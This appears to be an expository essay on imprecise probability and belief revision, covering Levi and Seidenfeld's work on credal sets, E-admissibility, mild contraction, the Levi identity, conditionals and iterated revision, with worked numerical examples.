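Robust Bayesian statisticians use sets of probabilities to check how much their conclusions depend on the prior distribution. Many common sets are prone to dilation. Suppose a statistician's best guess is that two coin tosses are fair and independent, but the statistician allows 10% of the weight to go to any other distribution. The probability of heads on the second toss then ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. After the first toss, the range widens to about 0.41 to 0.59, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that dilation depends on the shape of the set, not its size. Some sets that limit the ratio between the highest and lowest probability densities do not dilate.

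They used Levi's distinction between imprecise and indeterminate probability to explain how much dilation matters. A statistician can remove dilation by working out the probabilities more exactly if they are merely imprecise, but the dilation is permanent if they are indeterminate. Wasserman found that consequence unacceptable, and the paper records his disagreement with his coauthor. The two advised robust Bayesians not to worry yet, but not to dismiss the problem either. They cited real cases, including an expert system whose designers recommended not collecting the information that caused dilation.

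Statisticians also built on the 1995 theorem on sets of probability-utility pairs. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, simplified the theory for problems with finitely many states and prizes. Nau strengthened one axiom to guarantee that a prize's value never depends on the state in which the agent receives it, which the original theorem could not do. Nau also discussed Levi's way of representing an agent, which pairs every probability in one set with every utility in another. Nau thought this approach had no compelling basis in axioms but arose naturally in practice, because people often assess probabilities and utilities separately.

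Kadane and Seidenfeld applied sets of probabilities to clinical trials in 1990, using a set to represent the opinions of a group of experts. Researchers usually assign patients to treatments at random, partly to keep their own opinions from biasing the comparison. A strict Bayesian has trouble justifying this, since choosing at random never has a higher expected utility than choosing the best option. According to Seidenfeld, he and Kadane showed that a non-randomized trial that adapts as results come in might achieve many of the goals for which Fisher had recommended randomization.

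Since 1999, researchers in this area have met every two years at the International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (ISIPTA). Seidenfeld was a founding member of the society behind it and served as the society's president from 2009 to 2013. Levi wrote papers for the 1999 and 2003 meetings, gave a dinner address on convexity and E-admissibility in 2005, and paid tribute to Kyburg in a 2009 talk called "Busting Bayes". Seidenfeld told Augustin and colleagues that he hoped for a wider range of applications, but that these would require breakthroughs in computing.

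### Testing options by computer

A computer can apply E-admissibility without checking every probability function in the credal set. Suppose there are finitely many states and that linear inequalities, such as 0.25 ≤ P(E) ≤ 0.75, define the set. To test an option a, the program looks for a function p in the set such that

Σ p(s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0 for every rival b.

These conditions are also linear in the unknown probabilities, so the search is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The option is E-admissible if a solution exists.

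In the earlier menu, A and B are unit bets on and against E, and C is a sure 0.4. The program rejects C because accepting it would require a P(E) that is both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. A program for maximality would accept C because it would compare C with one bet at a time and could use a different probability for each comparison.

Levi's requirement that credal sets be convex makes the computation easier. If the credal set contains only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, a linear program that searches the whole interval between them will wrongly accept a sure 0.5 when the alternatives are A and B. The program has to test the two probabilities separately, which is easy, but sets with many separate parts require more work.

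How the program stores the set also matters. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, imagines tossing a soup can that may land on its top, bottom or side, and describes two convex credal sets that give each outcome the same range of probabilities. A bet that pays 1 if the can lands on its side and loses 1 if it lands on its top has a highest expected value of 0.45 in one set and 0.35 in the other. A program that stored only these ranges could not distinguish the two sets.

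### Decision trees

Decisions in several stages are harder because the number of plans grows quickly. If an agent makes three yes-or-no observations before choosing between two acts, there are eight possible results and, since a plan picks an act for each result, 2⁸ = 256 plans. An influence diagram, a graph of the decisions, uncertain events and payoffs, describes such a problem compactly but does not reduce the number of plans. A program that maximizes expected utility can avoid listing them by solving the last choice first and working backwards.

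Huntley and Troffaes (2009), in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, studied other rules. Suppose an agent can take 0 now or go on to a second choice, between a sure loss of 1 and a bet that pays 2 if E happens and loses 2 otherwise. Let P(E) range from 0.2 to 0.8. If the agent compares whole plans by E-admissibility, the plan that ends in the sure loss is ruled out because taking 0 is always better. But if the agent reaches the second choice and considers it separately, the agent may take the sure loss, since the bet has an expected value of −1.2 when P(E) is 0.2. Whether the agent may take the sure loss therefore depends on whether the comparison includes taking 0, which is no longer available at the second choice.

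Huntley and Troffaes proved that when agents compare whole plans, only a rule that ranks all the options can avoid this dependence. They also showed that avoiding it is enough for working backwards to succeed. The designer of a program that uses Levi's rule therefore cannot assume that working backwards and comparing whole plans will give the same answer. Seidenfeld (2007) makes the same point in *Decision Theories for Some IPs* with a version of the coin problem.

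### Later work on choice functions

Researchers in imprecise probability now commonly start from gambles that an agent finds desirable, meaning better than the status quo. According to Augustin and colleagues, Seidenfeld's analysis of decisions without ordering was the first developed study of sets of such gambles. Jasper De Bock and Gert de Cooman went further, using sets of *desirable option sets*. An option set is desirable if the agent judges that it contains at least one desirable gamble, even if the agent cannot say which.

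For example, suppose an agent can buy a unit bet on E or a unit bet against E for 0.5 each. If the credal set contains only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 for E, the bet against E has a positive expected gain at 0.25 and the bet on E has one at 0.75. The pair is therefore a desirable option set, although neither purchase is desirable by itself. If the credal set is the whole interval from 0.25 to 0.75, the pair is not desirable, because both purchases have an expected gain of zero when P(E) is 0.5. Option sets can therefore express the difference between convex and non-convex credal sets, which Seidenfeld and his co-authors had revealed with larger menus.

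In the 2022 Festschrift, De Bock and de Cooman used this framework to study a notion of independence that Seidenfeld had proposed implicitly, and related it to E-admissibility. In the same volume, Enrique Miranda and Arthur Van Camp examined the 2007 theorem on choice functions without its continuity condition, which excludes infinitely large or small differences in value. They found that the representation's main properties do not hold in general, but do in some important special cases.

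Christoph Jansen, Georg Schollmeyer and Thomas Augustin, also in the Festschrift, replaced the yes-or-no test of E-admissibility with measures of degree. One is how far an option is from passing. Against the two unit bets, neither a sure 0.49 nor a sure 0.4 is ever best, but at P(E) = 0.5 the first falls short by only 0.01 and the second by 0.1. Another is how securely an option passes. A sure 0.5 is among the best options only if P(E) is exactly 0.5, whereas a sure 0.6 is among the best anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. An adviser who is unsure of the credal set has good reason to prefer an option that passes more securely.

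Wheeler lists machine learning among the uses of credal sets, a term he traces to Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge*. In classification, the options are the labels a program can assign. Suppose a correct label is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and a program estimates that the probability of a tumor in a scan is between 0.3 and 0.6. Both "tumor" and "healthy" are then E-admissible, so the program can report both and leave the decision to a doctor. Γ-maximin would select only "healthy", because its lowest expected value is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for "tumor".

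## Changing one's beliefs as a decision

In *Gambling with Truth*, Levi gave a rule for deciding which answer to a question to accept. Suppose that exactly one of k answers is true. An agent with a degree of boldness b between 0 and 1 rejects each answer whose probability is below b/k and comes to believe that one of the remaining answers is true.

For example, a chemist wonders whether a liquid will turn red, white or blue, and gives these colors probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With b = 1 the threshold is 1/3, so the chemist accepts that the liquid will turn red. With b = 0.5 the threshold is 1/6, so the chemist rules out only blue and accepts "red or white".

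The rule comes from maximizing expected utility when the goals are truth and information. As Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, explains, Levi's agent in effect maximizes

Q(A) − b · M(A),

where Q(A) is the probability of A, and M(A) is higher the less information A carries. If the k answers are equally informative, M is 1/k for each. Weakening "red" to "red or white" therefore gains the probability of white and costs b/k. With b = 0.5, "red" scores about 0.43, "red or white" about 0.57, and suspending judgment among all three colors 0.50. A contradiction always scores 0 and complete suspension 1 − b, so an agent whose boldness is at most 1 never prefers a contradiction to suspending judgment.

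An earlier theory, which Levi and Carl Hempel developed independently, let the agent choose only between giving a complete answer and suspending judgment entirely. Olsson agrees that the agent should also be able to stop at "red or white", but he objects to Levi's calling this a potential answer, because someone who asked for the color would keep looking.

Kyburg held that one may accept any sufficiently probable statement. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, one may then accept about each ticket that it will lose, although one of them must win. Levi's rule avoids this problem if the question is which ticket will win, because no ticket's probability of winning is below b/1,000. But if the question is whether ticket 7 will win, there are only two answers, so the threshold is b/2. An agent with b = 0.1 will conclude that ticket 7 will lose, since its probability of winning, 0.001, is below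 0.05. By asking about one ticket after another, this agent could rule out 980 tickets and become certain that the winner is among the last 20. The rule's results therefore depend heavily on which question is asked. Levi treated finding the possible answers as a separate task, which he called abduction, after Charles Peirce.

### Giving up a belief

People also acquire beliefs without deciding to, for instance by looking out of a window. Levi called this routine expansion, because the agent follows a program for responding to such inputs. A routine expansion can contradict what the agent already believes, and then the agent must decide what to give up.

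Levi broke such changes into two steps. To revise by A, an agent who believes not-A first gives up not-A and then adds A:

K \* A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A.

Here K is the set of the agent's beliefs and everything that follows from them, and the symbols \*, ÷ and + stand for revision, contraction and expansion. Without the contraction, the agent would believe a contradiction, from which everything follows. *On Iterated Contraction* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2017) traces this equation, the *Levi identity*, to a paper Levi published in 1977. The AGM theory of 1985 used it to define revision in terms of contraction. Levi made the stronger claim that any reasonable change of belief is a series of expansions and contractions.

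How much should an agent give up? Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, has an example of someone thinking about a restaurant on the beach. From most to least plausible, the possible cases are:

1. The restaurant is open and it is sunny.
2. The restaurant is open and it is cloudy.
3. The restaurant is closed and it is sunny.
4. The restaurant is closed and it is cloudy.

At first the person believes that the restaurant is open and that it is sunny, so only case 1 is a serious possibility. To stop believing that the restaurant is open, the person must accept as possible at least one case in which it is closed. Under AGM, the person adds only the most plausible of these, case 3. The person still believes that it is sunny, since it is sunny in both cases. If the person then learns that the restaurant is open, only case 1 remains, and the person regains every original belief.

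AGM makes this a general requirement, the *recovery* postulate, under which giving up A and then adding it again restores every old belief. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave a well-known counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel. This happens because AGM contraction adds only possibilities in which Cleopatra had no child, so the reader still believes that if she had a child, she had both a son and a daughter.

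David Makinson, who helped develop AGM, replied that such examples bring in the agent's reasons for a belief, which a bare set of beliefs does not include. This explains why the example seems convincing. But an agent who never keeps track of reasons is a poor model of someone conducting an inquiry, and Levi rejected recovery.

### Mild contraction

AGM began with the idea that an agent should lose as little information as possible. Taken literally, this means that an agent who gives up a belief A should treat only one case in which A is false as possible, even if several are equally plausible. After revising by not-A, the agent would have an opinion about everything. AGM therefore requires the agent to treat all the most plausible cases in which A is false as possible, which gives up more information than necessary.

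Levi proposed minimizing the loss of informational *value* instead, since some information may be worth nothing to the inquiry. In the restaurant example, suppose the person's beliefs have a value of 3 after admitting case 2, 2 after admitting case 3, and 1 after admitting case 4. In Levi's mature theory, a contraction that admits several cases has the lowest of their values. The person must admit case 3 or case 4, so the best available value is 2, which they can get by admitting either case 3 alone or cases 2 and 3 together. When options tie, Levi recommends suspending judgment between them, so the person admits both cases.

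Levi called this *mild contraction*. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, reached the same operation without decision theory and called it *severe withdrawal*. They argued that an agent who allows for one case should also allow for every case that is at least as plausible. If the person allows for the restaurant being closed on a sunny day, it seems arbitrary to rule out the more plausible case that it is open on a cloudy day.

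| | AGM contraction | Mild contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cases admitted after giving up "open" | 1 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| What the person still believes | It is sunny | It is sunny or the restaurant is open |
| After learning that it is open | Open and sunny | Open |
| After learning that it is closed | Closed and sunny | Closed and sunny |

The last row shows that the two contractions lead to the same revision. This is true in general, so the choice between them makes no difference to an agent who always replaces a rejected belief with its negation. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Rationally Choosing Beliefs*, concedes that convincing cases of giving up a belief without replacing it are hard to find. His best example, from Alchourrón, is a legislature that repeals a law without passing a new one.

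Before Levi settled on mild contraction, Hansson and Olsson (1995), in *Levi Contractions and AGM Contractions*, studied the larger family to which it belongs. AGM selects from options that each admit one case in which A is false and no new case in which A is true. Levi also allows options that add any number of cases in which A is true. In the restaurant example, AGM has two options, case 3 and case 4, and Levi has four, because each can come with or without case 2. Hansson and Olsson proved a representation theorem for contractions that select from Levi's options. They also showed that AGM's two further postulates, which govern giving up "A and B", hold if the selection uses a measure of value on which losing information never makes the agent better off. Levi could therefore drop recovery and keep the rest of AGM's postulates.

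### Does mild contraction give up too much?

It seems odd that someone should stop believing that it is sunny because of doubts about a restaurant. The same problem arises under mild contraction for any two beliefs that are not logical truths. Either giving up the first means losing the second, or giving up the second means losing the first, or both. Rott and Pagnucco admit that this is undesirable when the beliefs are unrelated, and call it a "bitter pill".

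Levi replied that they had called the operation severe because they counted lost beliefs. By his measure the loss is as small as possible, so he called the contraction mild. This leaves open whether his measure is right, and in particular why the belief that it is sunny should be worth nothing once the restaurant is in doubt.

Arló-Costa and Levi give a better reply in *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value*. The possible cases are answers to a particular question. If the weather has no bearing on that question, the cases do not distinguish sunny from cloudy, so doubts about the restaurant cannot affect beliefs about the weather. But someone planning lunch on the beach cares about both, and then the objection stands.

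The two authors also identify the assumption behind the objection. Levi had a good reason not to add up the losses from each case admitted. If every additional case increased the loss, an agent with two equally good ways to give up A would have to choose one arbitrarily instead of suspending judgment. This reason applies to ties between cases in which A is false. Mild contraction needs the stronger assumption that admitting case 2, in which A is true, also adds no loss. Without that assumption, the person might keep the belief that it is sunny, and recovery could still fail in other examples.

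Arló-Costa and Levi defend the stronger assumption using *entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. On a natural principle, an agent who gives up A should keep everything more entrenched than A. Mild contraction keeps exactly those beliefs. Here "open" is more entrenched than "sunny", because "sunny" is already false in case 2, while the most plausible case in which "open" is false is case 3. The person can therefore give up "sunny" and keep "open", but not the reverse. AGM uses a less direct rule, which keeps B if "A or B" is more entrenched than A.

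Their main result is a complete set of postulates for mild contraction, which solved an open problem. The postulates include most of AGM's but replace recovery with *antitony*, which requires an agent who gives up A to lose everything they would lose by giving up "A and B". AGM violates antitony in the restaurant example, where giving up "open and sunny" admits case 2 and loses "sunny", but giving up "open" does neither. They presented the theorem at a 2004 workshop on nonmonotonic reasoning, the branch of AI that studies conclusions new information can overturn, and published it in a 2006 article.

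### Belief change without a ranking

In *Rationally Choosing Beliefs*, Arló-Costa combined Levi's view of contraction with his rejection of ordering. The German philosopher Hans Rott had shown that AGM selects among ways of giving up a belief with a choice function of the kind economists study, and that AGM's postulates correspond to familiar conditions on rational choice. AGM's strongest postulates require the agent to rank all the ways of giving up a belief.

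Arló-Costa considered an agent who values both simplicity and coherence and has no fixed way of trading one against the other. Such an agent might have three ways to give up a belief, a, b and c, and prefer c to b by both standards but be unable to compare a with either. If only a and b are available, both are permissible. If c is also available, only a and c are. This could not happen with a complete ranking, because if a and b tied for best and a remained best after c was added, b would too. An agent with divided values therefore violates one of AGM's postulates, even when choosing from the options AGM allows. Arló-Costa also considered making this kind of choice from Levi's larger set of options, and noted that no one had yet studied the resulting theory completely.

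### Conditionals

In a 1929 footnote, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that people assess "if A, then B" by hypothetically adding A to their beliefs and seeing whether B follows. Peter Gärdenfors, another AGM co-author, turned this into a test by which an agent believes "if A, then B" exactly when revising their beliefs by A leads them to believe B. He then proved that this test conflicts with AGM's postulates for revision.

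An example shows the trouble with treating conditionals as beliefs. A detective believes that either the butler or the gardener committed a murder, and so accepts "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did". The detective then learns that the gardener has an alibi and concludes that the butler did it. The conditional is no longer acceptable, because if the butler is innocent, the murderer must be someone other than the gardener. But the detective has only added a belief, so if the conditional had been one of the detective's beliefs, the detective would still hold it.

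Arló-Costa and Levi examined this conflict in a 1996 paper, whose results appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, Gärdenfors's test is incompatible even with a very weak requirement that goes back to Ramsey. The requirement is that when an agent with no opinion about A revises their beliefs to include A, they should simply add it. The proof assumes that adding a belief to an acceptable set of beliefs always yields another acceptable set, which some logicians deny when the set contains conditionals.

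Levi's solution was to deny that conditionals are beliefs. In his view, they express how an agent is committed to changing beliefs, and are neither true nor false. Each set of ordinary beliefs supports a separate set of conditionals. The agent accepts "if A, then B" when revising by A leads to believing B, and accepts its negation otherwise. AGM's postulates then apply only to the ordinary beliefs, and the contradiction disappears. The detective's new belief changes which conditionals the beliefs support.

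This solution affects what it means for a principle about conditionals to be valid. Gärdenfors counted a principle as valid if no consistent agent accepts its negation. Arló-Costa and Levi required that every consistent agent accept it. The two definitions disagree, for example, about the principle that if A and B are both true, then "if A, then B" holds. An agent who believes A and B will accept the conditional, so no consistent agent can reject the principle. But someone who has no opinion about whether it will rain cannot accept every instance of it. This person rejects "if 1 = 1, then it will rain", since supposing that 1 = 1 adds nothing. If they also accepted the instance on which rain makes that conditional true, they would have to conclude that it will not rain. Arló-Costa and Levi preferred the stricter definition, partly because the rule that infers B from A and "A implies B" can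 lead from principles that are valid in Gärdenfors's sense to one that is not.

They also found that Gärdenfors's test suits a different kind of belief change called *update*, which the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed in 1991. The test yields David Lewis's standard logic of conditionals only if the agent changes beliefs by update. Update separately modifies each case the agent considers possible and then combines the results, whereas revision selects the most plausible cases overall.

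Arló-Costa's other work on conditionals also connects with AI. His 1992 paper with Shapiro translated a standard logic of nonmonotonic reasoning into part of Lewis's system and related ones. With Parikh he later used conditional probability to distinguish full belief from a weaker state of expectation, so that an agent can give a proposition probability 1 without fully believing it. Suppose an agent gives probability 0 to a coin landing on its edge, but would conclude that it had done so on learning that it showed neither heads nor tails. The agent expects heads or tails, but fully believes only that the coin will land heads, tails or on its edge.

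### Repeated revision

An AI system that receives a stream of information has to revise its beliefs repeatedly. The Levi identity determines what an agent believes after one revision, but not how plausible the agent then finds the possibilities that conflict with those beliefs. The next revision depends on how plausible the agent finds them.

Suppose the person in the restaurant example learns that the restaurant is closed. Case 3 becomes the most plausible, so the person believes that the restaurant is closed and the weather is sunny. *Natural revision* moves only case 3 to the top, which gives the order 3, 1, 2, 4. *Lexicographic revision* moves every case in which the restaurant is closed above every case in which it is open, which gives 3, 4, 1, 2. If the person next learns that it is cloudy, case 4 becomes the most plausible under lexicographic revision, and the person still believes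 that the restaurant is closed. Under natural revision, case 2 becomes the most plausible, and the person goes back to believing that the restaurant is open.

Chandler and Booth (2019) show in *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* that the Levi identity fails if it is applied to everything an agent accepts, including conditionals. After revising by A, the agent must accept "if 1 = 1, then A". But adding A and drawing the ordinary logical consequences produces no new conditionals, so the agent must have accepted this one before adding A, and must therefore have believed A already. The same argument applies to every statement, including not-A, so no agent could have consistent beliefs.

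Chandler and Booth consider two ways to repair the identity. One uses rational closure, a cautious method for inferring further conditionals. The other, from Abhaya Nayak and colleagues, replaces the simple addition of A with an operation that also reorders the cases. That operation is itself a form of revision, so the repaired identity no longer defines revision in terms of contraction. Of the three standard methods that Chandler and Booth consider, only natural revision is compatible with both repairs, which is an unattractive result given how it handles the restaurant example.

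Konieczny and Pino Pérez argue that no repair can succeed completely. They found an ordering of cases for which the usual postulates allow five results of revising by A but only three results of giving up not-A, so some methods of revision cannot be defined in terms of contraction. Chandler and Booth reply that this matters only if all those methods are rational, and further postulates might exclude some of them. But they also give a more persuasive argument for the same conclusion. On one plausible way of deriving contraction from revision, two reasonable methods of revision yield the same contraction, so the contraction does not determine which method the agent uses.

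Liberatore instead asks which orderings a method can eventually reach. Lexicographic revision can reverse any ordering, but it can never make two cases equally plausible if they were not already. *Full meet revision*, which ranks the most plausible cases that fit the new information above all others and treats the others as equal, can create ties but cannot reverse an ordering.

*Severe revision* can do both. In the restaurant example, it ranks case 3 first, cases 1 and 2 tied for second, and case 4 last. Mild contraction followed by natural revision gives the same order, because giving up "open" makes cases 1, 2 and 3 equally plausible. Liberatore proves that a series of severe revisions can turn any ordering into any other, except the one in which all cases are equally plausible.
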